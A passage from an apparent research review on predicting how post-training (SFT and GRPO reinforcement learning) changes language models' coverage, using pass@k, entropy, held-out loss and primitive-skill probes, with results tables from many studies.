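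Gemma is instruction-tuned, so this is not strictly a base-model result. But it shows that a forecaster can see no successes in a thousand sampled attempts at a problem that the model will solve easily after training on something else.

Gemma's results on BoxNet also show that coverage can rise while pass@1, the average success rate, falls. Gemma solved 14 new problems, with 1,011 correct samples on them, but produced 2,819 fewer correct samples on the 16 problems it could already solve.

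### New routes or rare ones

The trained Qwen model sometimes solved problems by a different method, which Cheng and colleagues call a route. In 12.7% of its responses, it used a route missing from 16 base-model samples on the same question. This is weak evidence of novelty because 16 samples can easily miss a route the base model can use.

The base model might produce a similar share of "new" routes if sampled again. Suppose it uses one main route 85% of the time and 15 others 1% of the time each. A set of 16 samples would contain 3.2 different routes on average, close to the 3.24 that Cheng and colleagues measured. In a second set of samples from the same model, 12.8% of responses would use a route missing from the first. Real routes will be less evenly spread, but the example shows that the 12.7% figure could arise without training creating any new routes. Comparing two independent sets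 of base samples would show how large a share to expect from resampling alone.

The evidence that training changed how often the model uses each route is stronger. On one programming question, all 16 base samples compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used a faster method called binary search. The base model's rate of using binary search could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence), but even then training would have raised it about fourfold. The average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, even though the trained model used some that hadn't appeared in the base model's samples.

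### How training loses coverage

When every sampled answer to a prompt fails, the group carries no training signal, so it does not directly discourage a rare correct solution that the samples missed. Zhou (2026) argues in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that the damage comes from updates on other prompts, which change the same weights and make the model's outputs less varied. The rare solution to a hard prompt may therefore disappear before training ever samples it.

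Zhou predicts that the losses will occur mainly on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of samples but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256 samples (a success rate above about 0.2%). To test this, Zhou drew eight samples from the base model on each training prompt. If none was correct, Zhou applied no GRPO update for that prompt, only a penalty for moving away from the base model. With Qwen2.5-7B and three random seeds, this method improved both pass@1 and coverage compared with ordinary GRPO.

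A forecaster could apply the same idea by counting the boundary problems in the base model's samples to estimate how much coverage is at risk, but the count would miss some losses. Qwen's base model solved the pairwise-difference problem 37% of the time, far above Zhou's range for boundary problems, yet after reinforcement learning the model never solved it.

Like reinforcement learning, SFT can reduce coverage, depending on how the examples are arranged. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on GSM8K questions with half the solutions in code and half in words. When each question had only one kind of solution, pass@k at large k rose at first and then dropped sharply, as the model learned to commit to one method per question even though nothing in the question showed which to use. When each question appeared with both kinds, the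 model kept both methods available and pass@k at large k fell only slightly.

Nguyen and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage without further training by forcing more variety in the first tokens of each answer. This suggests that the fine-tuned models could still use some of the abandoned methods but rarely started on them. It also means that two training sets with the same overall mixture of solutions can affect coverage differently, and that we couldn't predict which effect to expect from the base model's samples.

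### Problems chosen because base models fail

Most mathematics tests are poorly suited to detecting new abilities because base models already solve nearly every problem on them within 1,024 samples. To avoid this, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark from high-school-level problems that common open models of up to 8 billion parameters fail to solve even when sampled many times. The problems come from two existing collections, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR.

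They report that two models trained by reinforcement learning, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, do poorly on it at k = 1,024. The first is the model from *ProRL*, so the result is evidence against the idea that longer training is enough. Both models are very small, though, and a larger one might do better after the same training.

A small gain on such a benchmark would also be hard to interpret. If the base model's true success rate on a problem is 0.1%, it has about a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so it may be able to solve some of the selected problems if sampled again. A fair comparison would use new samples from the base model alongside those from the trained one.

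### What pass@k cannot show about diversity

Pass@k on a single problem depends only on the success rate. A model that solves a problem by one method 30% of the time has the same pass@k, at every k, as a model that solves it by three methods 10% of the time each. The second model may be a better starting point for further training, since one of its methods might work on problems where the others fail.

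Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, show this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model that already had some post-training. They trained one copy with GRPO and another by SFT on its own shortest correct answers. Both copies reached a pass@32 of 0.97 on GSM8K, but the GRPO copy's correct solutions were less varied, with about 15% fewer distinct three-word sequences relative to their length. The gap was almost the same after they cut all the solutions to equal length. This is a crude measure of variety, because two solutions can use different words for the same method.

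The same experiment shows why every comparison needs to include the starting model. On 100 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, the GRPO copy had a higher pass@1 than the other copy. But the starting model scored at least as well as either copy, so GRPO's apparent advantage came from losing less accuracy than the other copy during training.

### Larger models and longer runs

The before-and-after comparisons described here use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs last only a few hundred steps. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes using pass@k with many samples on base models of up to 120 billion parameters, so measuring larger base models is feasible. It recommends leaving out worked examples on hard problems, because they can limit how long the model reasons. Finding out what training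 added also requires scores for the trained model.

Post-trained frontier systems have settled open problems in mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported that month. OpenAI has not published how often the base model would produce such an argument, so outsiders can't tell whether post-training made a rare argument common or led to one that the base model would practically never have sampled.

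## When the model has the parts of a solution but never the whole

A base model that never solves a problem may still be able to carry out every step of the solution. Suppose a proof has ten steps. The model carries out each step correctly 95% of the time when told which one comes next, but picks the right next step on its own only 30% of the time. The chance of a complete proof is (0.95 × 0.3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 280,000. A thousand samples would almost certainly contain no success, yet the model would score 95% on a test of the separate steps.

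If some training raised the chance of picking the right next step from 30% to 80%, the model in the example would complete about 6% of its proofs, which is plenty for GRPO to reinforce. A model that couldn't carry out the steps would also fail a thousand times, but choosing better steps wouldn't help it, so the forecast for it should be different.

### Teaching single functions and withholding the combinations

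Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, set up an experiment in which they knew exactly which parts a model had. They wrote 25 short functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels or rotating its letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training, first worked out the results of single functions using their definitions. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its own correct answers, a method called rejection fine-tuning, with the definitions deleted from the prompts. Afterwards the model had to recall what func_16 does from its name alone.

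The researchers then split the functions into two sets, trained the model on one and tested it on combinations of functions from the other. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised single-function accuracy to about 90%. If combining functions had added no errors, the model would have solved about 81% (0.9 × 0.9) of pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)). It solved fewer than 25% of pairs and almost none of the longer chains.

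Reinforcement learning on pairs worked much better. The model reached 64% on pairs, and its accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although it had trained on neither. The skill carried over only partly, since 64% on pairs implies 80% per function, which would give 51% on chains of three and 41% on chains of four. Part of the shortfall may come from functions that lengthen the string, which makes the later steps harder.

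The kind of mistake the model made also changed after training on pairs. Before, more than half of its answers to chains of three functions left out part of the chain, and over a third combined the functions incorrectly. Afterwards, no answer left out part of the chain, and most of the remaining errors came from misapplying a single function.

To test transfer to a different task, Yuan and colleagues used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They taught a model the basic skills for both Countdown and the string task, but ran reinforcement learning only on the string task. On Countdown puzzles with three numbers, the model scored about 17% before reinforcement learning, 20% after training on single string functions, and 35% after training that included pairs of functions. A model trained on pairs of string functions but never taught the basic Countdown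 skills failed completely.

After repeated rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs, the model scored only 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on chains of three. The model could imitate only the complete solutions it happened to sample, so this result doesn't rule out teaching combination by imitation. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model reached about 40% on chains of four string functions after supervised training on combined problems, and about 50% after subsequent reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage stayed below 3% with twice as many tokens.

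In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the starting model could already solve many of the pairs given enough samples. The gains on longer chains are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a combination the model sometimes manages, but not that it can find one that never appears in the samples.

### Combining skills in mathematics

String functions are artificial, and real mathematical skills are harder to separate. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning on separate skills often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because no training problem rewarded combining skills.

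*Composition-RL* (2026) supports that explanation. It joins mathematics problems so that solving one requires the answer to another, and trains on the joined pairs. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 69%, against 40% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills might not be enough for the combined tasks. Two training runs from the same base model could therefore have very different results depending on whether the prompts require combining skills.

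### Measuring the parts and the whole

Qu proposes measuring two properties of a base model before post-training. One is effective support, estimated by pass@k on the complete problem at the largest practical k. The other is primitive coverage, which is how well the model performs each component skill on its own.

To measure primitive coverage, the researcher takes a verified solution from a person, a stronger model or a program, and splits it into steps. For each step, the researcher writes a probe that gives the model the correct intermediate result and names the operation to perform. A problem's coverage is the model's lowest success rate on any of its probes, because one missing skill can block the whole solution.

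The two measurements define three regimes:

- **Amplification:** support and coverage are both high. Reinforcement learning should mainly make existing successes more frequent, so pass@1 should rise more than pass@k at large k.
- **Composition-limited:** coverage is high but support is low. If training finds any complete solutions to reward, pass@1 and large-k success should both rise. If it doesn't, the model needs combined examples, easier problems or rewards for partial progress.
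- **Acquisition-limited:** both are low. Some skill seems to be missing or unreliable, and the developer may have to teach it before reinforcement learning can work.

A model can also solve the complete problem but fail the probes. It may be using a different method or have memorised the answer, or the probes may be badly designed. Qu recommends reading the successful solutions to find out. The boundaries between regimes depend on thresholds the researcher must choose, and Qu has no principled way of setting them.

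Another measurement, the handoff curve, shows which part of a solution is difficult for the model. The researcher gives the model the first t steps of a verified solution and measures H(t), the probability that it completes the rest correctly. H(0) is the ordinary success rate, and Qu calls H(t) − H(0) the composition gap. In the ten-step example, H would be about 0.002 after five steps, 0.08 after eight and 0.29 after nine. Each additional step supplied would multiply it by about 3.5. If the solution depended on one unusual idea at step four, the curve would stay near zero until the model received that step and then jump. A few hundred samples could reveal either pattern, even if the model would need hundreds of thousands of samples to solve the problem unaided.

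A model can show a positive composition gap without having trouble combining skills. A model that always picked the right step and carried it out correctly 95% of the time would go from H(0) = 0.60 to H(5) = 0.77, because it would have fewer steps left to get wrong. The forecaster should compare the measured curve with the curve predicted from the probes.

### Two operations and three small models

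Qu tested the two axes on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using two operations on five-digit strings. One rotates the string left by one place, and the other adds three to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations and used both kinds. The model earned a reward only if every intermediate string was correct.

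SFT taught the models each of the two operations separately. Some copies then trained for one pass on 100 or 300 examples that combined both operations. Every copy went through the same GRPO procedure, repeated with three random seeds.

| Model | Combined examples | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@64 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
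| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.87 |

All nine checkpoints in the table scored about 100% on the probes for each operation. Without combined examples, the two Qwen models gained nothing from GRPO, so mastering each operation separately was not enough. With 100 combined examples, GRPO improved both models. With 300, SFT alone had already brought Gemma to 0.96, so GRPO could add little.

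Gemma improved without any combined examples, perhaps because it could already solve a few of the training prompts occasionally. In its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 prompts at least once in 64 samples each before GRPO. If it solved each of those 6 only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, there was a 64% chance that none of the 9,600 samples drawn on the 150 test problems would succeed. The zero in the table was therefore weak evidence that Gemma couldn't solve such problems, and sampling the training prompts gave a better forecast than sampling the test problems.

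Qu also trained checkpoints that had learned only the rotation separately. After 300 combined examples, they solved between 2% and 9% of the test problems within 64 samples, and GRPO then raised their pass@1 to between 0.17 and 0.40. They still scored about zero on the probe for the other operation, which they could use within a chain but not when asked for it alone. A forecast based on that probe would have wrongly predicted failure.

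The experiment covered 18 checkpoints. A forecaster who predicted improvement whenever pass@64 was above zero would have been right about 17 of them, missing only Gemma without combined examples. Predicting improvement whenever the model passed both probes would have been right about 13. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that primitive coverage adds predictive power beyond success on the complete problem. Of the nine checkpoints with a pass@64 of zero, only one improved, and it was among the three that had mastered both operations. This is a slight hint that primitive coverage might add predictive power, but one case is far too little to rely on.

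How a model learned its skills may matter as well as whether it has them. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026) varied the pretraining data and found that pretraining had to organise the separate skills into procedures, not just expose the model to them. Reinforcement learning could then shorten those procedures.

### Training at the edge of competence

Gemma needed only a few solvable training prompts, which suggests that developers could deliberately include some prompts the model can already solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how hard those prompts should be. They generated arithmetic word problems, measured difficulty by the number of operations needed, and pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The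 model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 samples, but almost none with 15 to 20. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

The researchers then ran GRPO on about 200,000 samples from different difficulty ranges. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 points, both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. When they trained on problems with 17 to 20 operations, the reward stopped rising early because successes were too rare. The reward also levelled off when they trained on problems within the pretraining range. On those problems, pass@1 improved but pass@128 did not, because it was already close to its maximum.

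A forecaster who sampled only the hardest problems would have seen almost no successes and predicted that training would fail. This would have been true of training on those problems, but training on slightly easier ones would have worked. Zhang and colleagues call the range of difficulty where training helps the model's edge of competence. They recommend choosing problems that the model fails on one attempt but solves within k attempts, and retesting the problems as the model improves.

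The same study also tested how much pretraining on a subject a model needs before reinforcement learning can help with it. One group of models was pretrained on problems about zoo animals at every difficulty, but on problems about schools only in their simplest, two-operation form. When the school problems made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning on both subjects did not produce transfer to school problems. At 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations. These percentages aren't general thresholds, since 0.1% was enough for substantial transfer in another experiment, where the school problems covered the full range of difficulty.

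With total compute held fixed, using part of it for continued pretraining on problems at the edge of the model's competence before reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The extra pretraining served much the same purpose as Qu's combined examples.

### Planning a solution and carrying it out

Ordinary mathematics problems don't list the operations they require, so a model has to plan its solution as well as carry it out. Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, measured these two abilities separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on the MATH dataset and drew 64 samples on each MATH-500 problem. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each sample contained all the essential steps of a reference solution and, if so, checked the steps for errors.

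Even the smallest model found a valid plan for most problems, but larger models were much better at carrying out their plans. GRPO improved execution at every size and had less effect on planning. It removed many elementary arithmetic and logic mistakes but few errors in high-school mathematics.

Qin and colleagues also broke down the 1.5-billion-parameter model's gains by problem. The largest gains on training problems were about 45 points, for those the model had solved in 40% of samples before GRPO. The largest gains on test problems were about 35 points, for those it had solved in about 60%. GRPO made two previously unsolved training problems solvable but no previously unsolved test problems, a limit the researchers call a coverage wall.

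But MATH-500 is a weak test of planning, because its solutions average only three or four steps and even a tiny model can plan most of them. The researchers therefore built an artificial task in which the model had to work out a hidden sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning expanded coverage more when they removed misleading cues, reduced the number of possible actions, or used four times as many training problems.

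Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's choice of method if the model already knows more than one. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct an unfamiliar form of arithmetic. One version learned to work forwards from the start of a problem, one learned to work backwards from its end, and one saw both methods, assigned at random. All three scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the version with both methods reached at least 95% on them, because it had learned which method suited which problem. The forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Accuracy after SFT did not predict this difference, but reading the samples would have shown that only one version used both methods.

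### Habits of verification and backtracking

Some useful components are habits that apply to many problems. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four: checking results (verification), abandoning an approach that isn't working (backtracking), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. They trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown with the same PPO procedure for 250 steps. Both models' scores started low, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before training, Qwen's samples showed all four habits more often than Llama's.

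Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides these habits, so the researchers changed Llama's habits directly by fine-tuning it on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to show particular habits. After fine-tuning on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text as long as the real solutions, left its accuracy at about 30% to 35%. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct answers.

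Llama could also learn the habits from more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages rich in the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked solutions, and continued pretraining Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. Llama then matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. Pretraining on the same amount of mathematical text with few of the habits led to only limited improvement.

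A forecaster can count these habits in a base model's samples even when none of the samples is correct. It is less clear whether the count adds any information beyond pass@k. A model that backtracks tries more combinations within each answer, so the fine-tuning may also have raised Llama's success rate before reinforcement learning began. The useful habits probably also vary by task. After Llama had learned all four, training on Countdown strengthened backtracking and verification but made subgoals and working backwards less common.

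## Measurements that predicted the result of training

To test whether a measurement predicts the result of training, researchers have to measure several models, train them all the same way, and see which ones end up better. This is expensive, so most studies compare only a handful of models. Many of these are SFT checkpoints rather than base models.

### Pass@64 and held-out loss

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million processor-hours. In their main experiment they took two models that had already been instruction-tuned, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, and fine-tuned them on worked mathematics solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs (passes through the examples). They then trained each checkpoint with GRPO and recorded its average pass@1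 on seven mathematics tests.

They tested pass@1, pass@64 (estimated from 256 samples per problem) and held-out loss as predictors. Held-out loss is the average next-token loss on solutions from the SFT dataset that they did not train on. For each predictor, they fitted a straight line to some of the checkpoints and used it to predict the final scores of the others. They repeated this for 100 random splits.

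The table gives two measures of how accurate the predictions were. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The rank correlation compares only the checkpoints' predicted order with their actual order, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| Measured before reinforcement learning | Llama, R² | Mistral, R² | Llama, rank correlation | Mistral, rank correlation |
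|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Pass@64 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Held-out loss | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Average of the last two predictions | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Pass@64 and held-out loss both predicted the final scores better than pass@1 did, for both Llama and Mistral. The results were weaker for Mistral, where averaging the two predictions gave a lower R² than held-out loss alone. These results come from only a few checkpoints. The Llama R² figures come from fitting a line to five checkpoints and predicting eleven, and the Mistral figures from fitting five and predicting five. For Mistral, the R² of pass@64 varied by about 0.32 from split to split. The final scores are also the best that Kang and colleagues found over at least four training runs per checkpoint, so forecasts will probably be less accurate for a developer who does only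 one run.

Pass@1 was misleading mainly when the model saw the same examples many times. Mistral's pass@1 after SFT kept rising through four epochs of SFT, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. Held-out loss can be used to detect this kind of overfitting, because it rises as the model moves probability away from valid solutions it has not seen. Some repetition still helped, since in most experiments two epochs on half the examples gave better final results than one epoch on all of them.

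Held-out loss predicts well here, even though pretraining loss is a poor guide to coverage, because the comparison is much narrower. All the checkpoints come from one starting model and one dataset, and the held-out text consists of solutions to the kind of problem the model will train on. Even then, how well loss predicts depends on which result is being predicted. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) fine-tuned agents to answer questions and found that held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch in 10 of 11 runs, while task success always peaked at the third epoch or later. Choosing checkpoints by loss would have lowered pass@1 by 2.1 to 6.7 points. So when held-out loss rises during fine-tuning, the model's current score can improve while its score after reinforcement learning gets worse.

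In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the training procedure fixed and changed the SFT data, choosing the shortest solutions, the longest, random ones or mixtures. Training on short solutions raised pass@1 quickly but often led to worse final results. Pass@64 predicted the final scores with an R² of 0.92 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.58 and 0.73 for pass@1. The researchers could not use held-out loss as a predictor, because each dataset would need its own held-out text and the losses would not be comparable.

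The study included one true base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, but its results did not allow a similar test. Most of its checkpoints finished with nearly the same score after reinforcement learning, which left little for any measurement to predict. SFT had raised pass@1 substantially, yet some of the SFT checkpoints finished below the base model trained without any SFT.

### When the highest-scoring checkpoint finishes last

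Aphale and Liu found a case where choosing a checkpoint by its pass@1 would have been worse than choosing one at random. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems for 1 to 5.8 epochs, then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. They used three random seeds and tested the models on 40 programming problems. The table shows averages over the seeds.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before, nats | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
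|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.932 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.901 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.907 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.902 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.897 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p

The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats when two tokens each have half. With only two possible tokens, the highest entropy in the table would correspond to a split of about 94% to 6%, and the lowest to about 97.4% to 2.6%. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the start of the answer, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model's answers vary later on. The measurement takes one pass through the network per problem and no sampling.

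Across the 15 combinations of checkpoint and seed, entropy had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the best pass@10 during GRPO. Pass@64 had a correlation of 0.57, although it barely varied between checkpoints. Pass@1 had the strongest correlation of the three, at −0.75, but using it as a predictor requires knowing that a lower pass@1 goes with a higher peak. The number of SFT epochs, which requires no measurement, ranked the five checkpoints correctly by average peak. More SFT raised pass@1 and generally lowered entropy, so this experiment can't show that entropy predicts anything beyond what the number of epochs already does.

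The result also depends on which score is being predicted. The first and last checkpoints differ by 0.325 in peak score but by only 0.044 in the final evaluation, where the 1.9-epoch checkpoint did best. Aphale and Liu suggest treating a checkpoint as high-risk if its entropy is below 0.18 nats, but this rule would have flagged the 1.9-epoch checkpoint. The two evaluations are also not fully consistent, since the 5.8-epoch checkpoint scored higher in the final evaluation than at its supposed peak.

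They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and found no such reversal. After GRPO, four checkpoints scored between 0.841 and 0.884 on pass@10 and ranked in the same order as before. The checkpoint with the highest entropy scored lowest. The differences are small, but they don't support the idea that higher entropy generally means a better starting point.

### Whether low entropy causes the failure

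Aphale and Liu propose that low entropy starts a vicious circle. A low-entropy model writes nearly identical answers to each problem, so few groups of eight answers have the mixed results that GRPO needs. As the success rate falls, more groups fail completely and the model can no longer recover. In one seed, the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 fell from 0.085 after 50 steps to 0.020 after 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups would have provided no training signal. DeepSeek's checkpoints started with pass@1 above 0.35, far above the level at which most groups provide no signal.

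This explains why a model might get stuck, but not why the success rate started to fall. The checkpoint started with a pass@1 of 0.187. If every problem had that rate, only 19% of groups would have lacked a signal at the start. Groups without a signal also can't directly push the success rate down, so something else must have started the decline.

Their attempts to repair the model don't settle the question. A KL penalty, which they tried at only one strength, made both the 1.0-epoch and the 5.8-epoch checkpoints worse. They also raised entropy directly with label smoothing, an SFT method that moves a little probability from the correct token to every other token in the vocabulary. In the single seed they tried, pass@1 before GRPO rose to 0.600, but pass@10 during GRPO never exceeded 0.214, the worst result in the study. They argue that the added variety was useless because most of it went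 to irrelevant tokens. That would make correct answers rarer, which is hard to reconcile with the higher pass@1.

Other researchers have found that the checkpoint with the highest SFT score can be a bad starting point for reinforcement learning, though they explain it differently. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* attributes this to excessive drift from the base model's distribution. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to a mismatch between the fixed examples used in SFT and the model's own answers during reinforcement learning. Longer SFT could lower entropy, increase drift and widen this mismatch together, so a correlation between any one of them and the result of reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the cause.

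Too little SFT can also be a problem, and entropy alone would not reveal it. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three checkpoints, whose entropies fell from 0.281 to 0.184 to 0.024 nats as SFT continued. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 9.7% to 15.2% and then 15.8%, while success over several attempts rose from 23.4% to 30.5% and then fell to 27.0%. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest entropy would select the first, which solved the fewest problems on either measure. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model collapsed when it started from epoch 1 or epoch 16 of SFT. The researchers had chosen epoch 8 as the better starting point based on pass@k and answer length, although epoch 16 had a higher pass@1.

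### Changing the variety of the SFT examples

Changing variety on purpose gives stronger evidence than comparing checkpoints trained for different lengths of time. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) selected two SFT sets of equal size from one pool of verified solutions. They described each solution by the kinds and order of its reasoning steps. One set was spread widely over these descriptions, and the other came from a single dense region. Everything else about the training was the same.

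After reinforcement learning, the OLMo3-7B model trained on the diverse set scored 16.9 points higher on pass@8 than the other model, on types of puzzle that appeared in reinforcement learning but not in SFT. Within eight attempts, it solved 1,133 questions that the other model missed, and missed 53 that the other model solved. These are single runs, but the effect also appeared with Qwen3 models. In another experiment, one model wrote every candidate solution, which ruled out a benefit from mixing the styles of several teachers. Selecting a diverse set still raised average pass@8 over ten mathematics tests by 3.39 to 6.17 points.

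The comparison set was deliberately repetitive, so the benefit looks larger than a developer would usually see. Compared with random selection and several other selection methods, the gain was 1.2% to 10.8% of the average score.

Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics prompts from each of two OLMo3-7B checkpoints, one trained on diverse solutions and the other on similar ones. The diverse checkpoint gave both right and wrong answers to 54.7% of the prompts, compared with 46.9% for the other, although its average accuracy was slightly lower. This count is easy for a forecaster to make and is close to what GRPO needs. But the difference is only 35 prompts against 30, which could easily be chance. The checkpoints they trained on puzzles showed the same pattern, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. The experiment is good evidence that variety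 in the SFT data improves the starting point, but weaker evidence that the share of mixed results explains why.

### Perplexity before fine-tuning

A developer choosing between base models has to predict the results of SFT before doing any. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested predictors on 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model. Each variant was pretrained on a further 100 billion tokens, and the variants differed in training objective, data mixture or filtering method. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned them all on commonsense reasoning, answering questions from retrieved documents, and answering questions from memory. They then measured how often each predictor picked the variant that did better after fine-tuning, across all 1,225 pairs.

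Choosing the variant with the lower perplexity was right for only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, so always choosing the one with the higher perplexity would have been right for 62% to 67%.

The likely reason is that some variants were not trained mainly to predict the next token. Span corruption, for example, hides short passages of a text and trains the model to fill them in. A model trained this way can be worse at next-token prediction but still respond well to fine-tuning, so perplexity partly reflects the training objective. When Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on hidden passages instead, it identified the better variant in 61% to 70% of pairs. The score on document questions, with worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, identified the better variant in 70% to 77%.

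Among models of increasing size, lower perplexity usually goes with better results after fine-tuning, so low perplexity isn't bad in itself. Whether a higher value of a predictor goes with better or worse results can depend on how the candidates differ. The direction also changed for pass@1, which had a rank correlation of about 0.75 for Kang and colleagues' Llama checkpoints and −0.75 for Aphale and Liu's Qwen checkpoints. Before relying on a predictor, a developer should check that it has worked on candidates that differ in the same way as their own.

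Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five predictors and tested it on variants left out of its training. It was right for about 75% of pairs overall, but its accuracy ranged from near chance for the fifth of pairs with the closest results to about 90% for the fifth with the largest differences. A developer would have had to fine-tune the classifier's top seven or eight choices to be sure of including the best variant.

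### Telling good responses from flawed ones

Few-shot scores work as a predictor when a question has a short correct answer. Requests for medical advice or creative writing have no such answer, and a base model may not produce a recognisable reply to them. Li and colleagues therefore use a method they call RuDE, which tests whether the model can tell a good response from a flawed one.

Each pair starts with a request and a list of criteria for a good response, such as including a safety warning or following a required format. Gemini-3-Pro writes a response, and GPT-4.1 checks it against every criterion and sends it back for correction until it passes. Gemini then writes a second version of similar length that breaks one to five chosen criteria but meets the others. Human reviewers who checked 100 examples agreed with the labels 92% of the time. The full set has 28,683 pairs covering medicine,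 law and finance, complex instructions, and creative writing.

The paper defines the score as a comparison of log-likelihoods, but in the experiments the model has to identify the better of two responses. The prompt contains two solved examples followed by both responses, labelled A and B in random order. The choice is easier when the worse response has more flaws. On complex instructions, DeepSeek-V3.1's base model was right 93.1% of the time when the flawed response broke five criteria, and 70.1% when it broke one.

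Li and colleagues scored 16 base models, ranging from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, and compared the scores with how well each model's existing instruction-tuned version wrote its own responses. The correlation was 0.91 on AdvancedIF, a test of following complex instructions.

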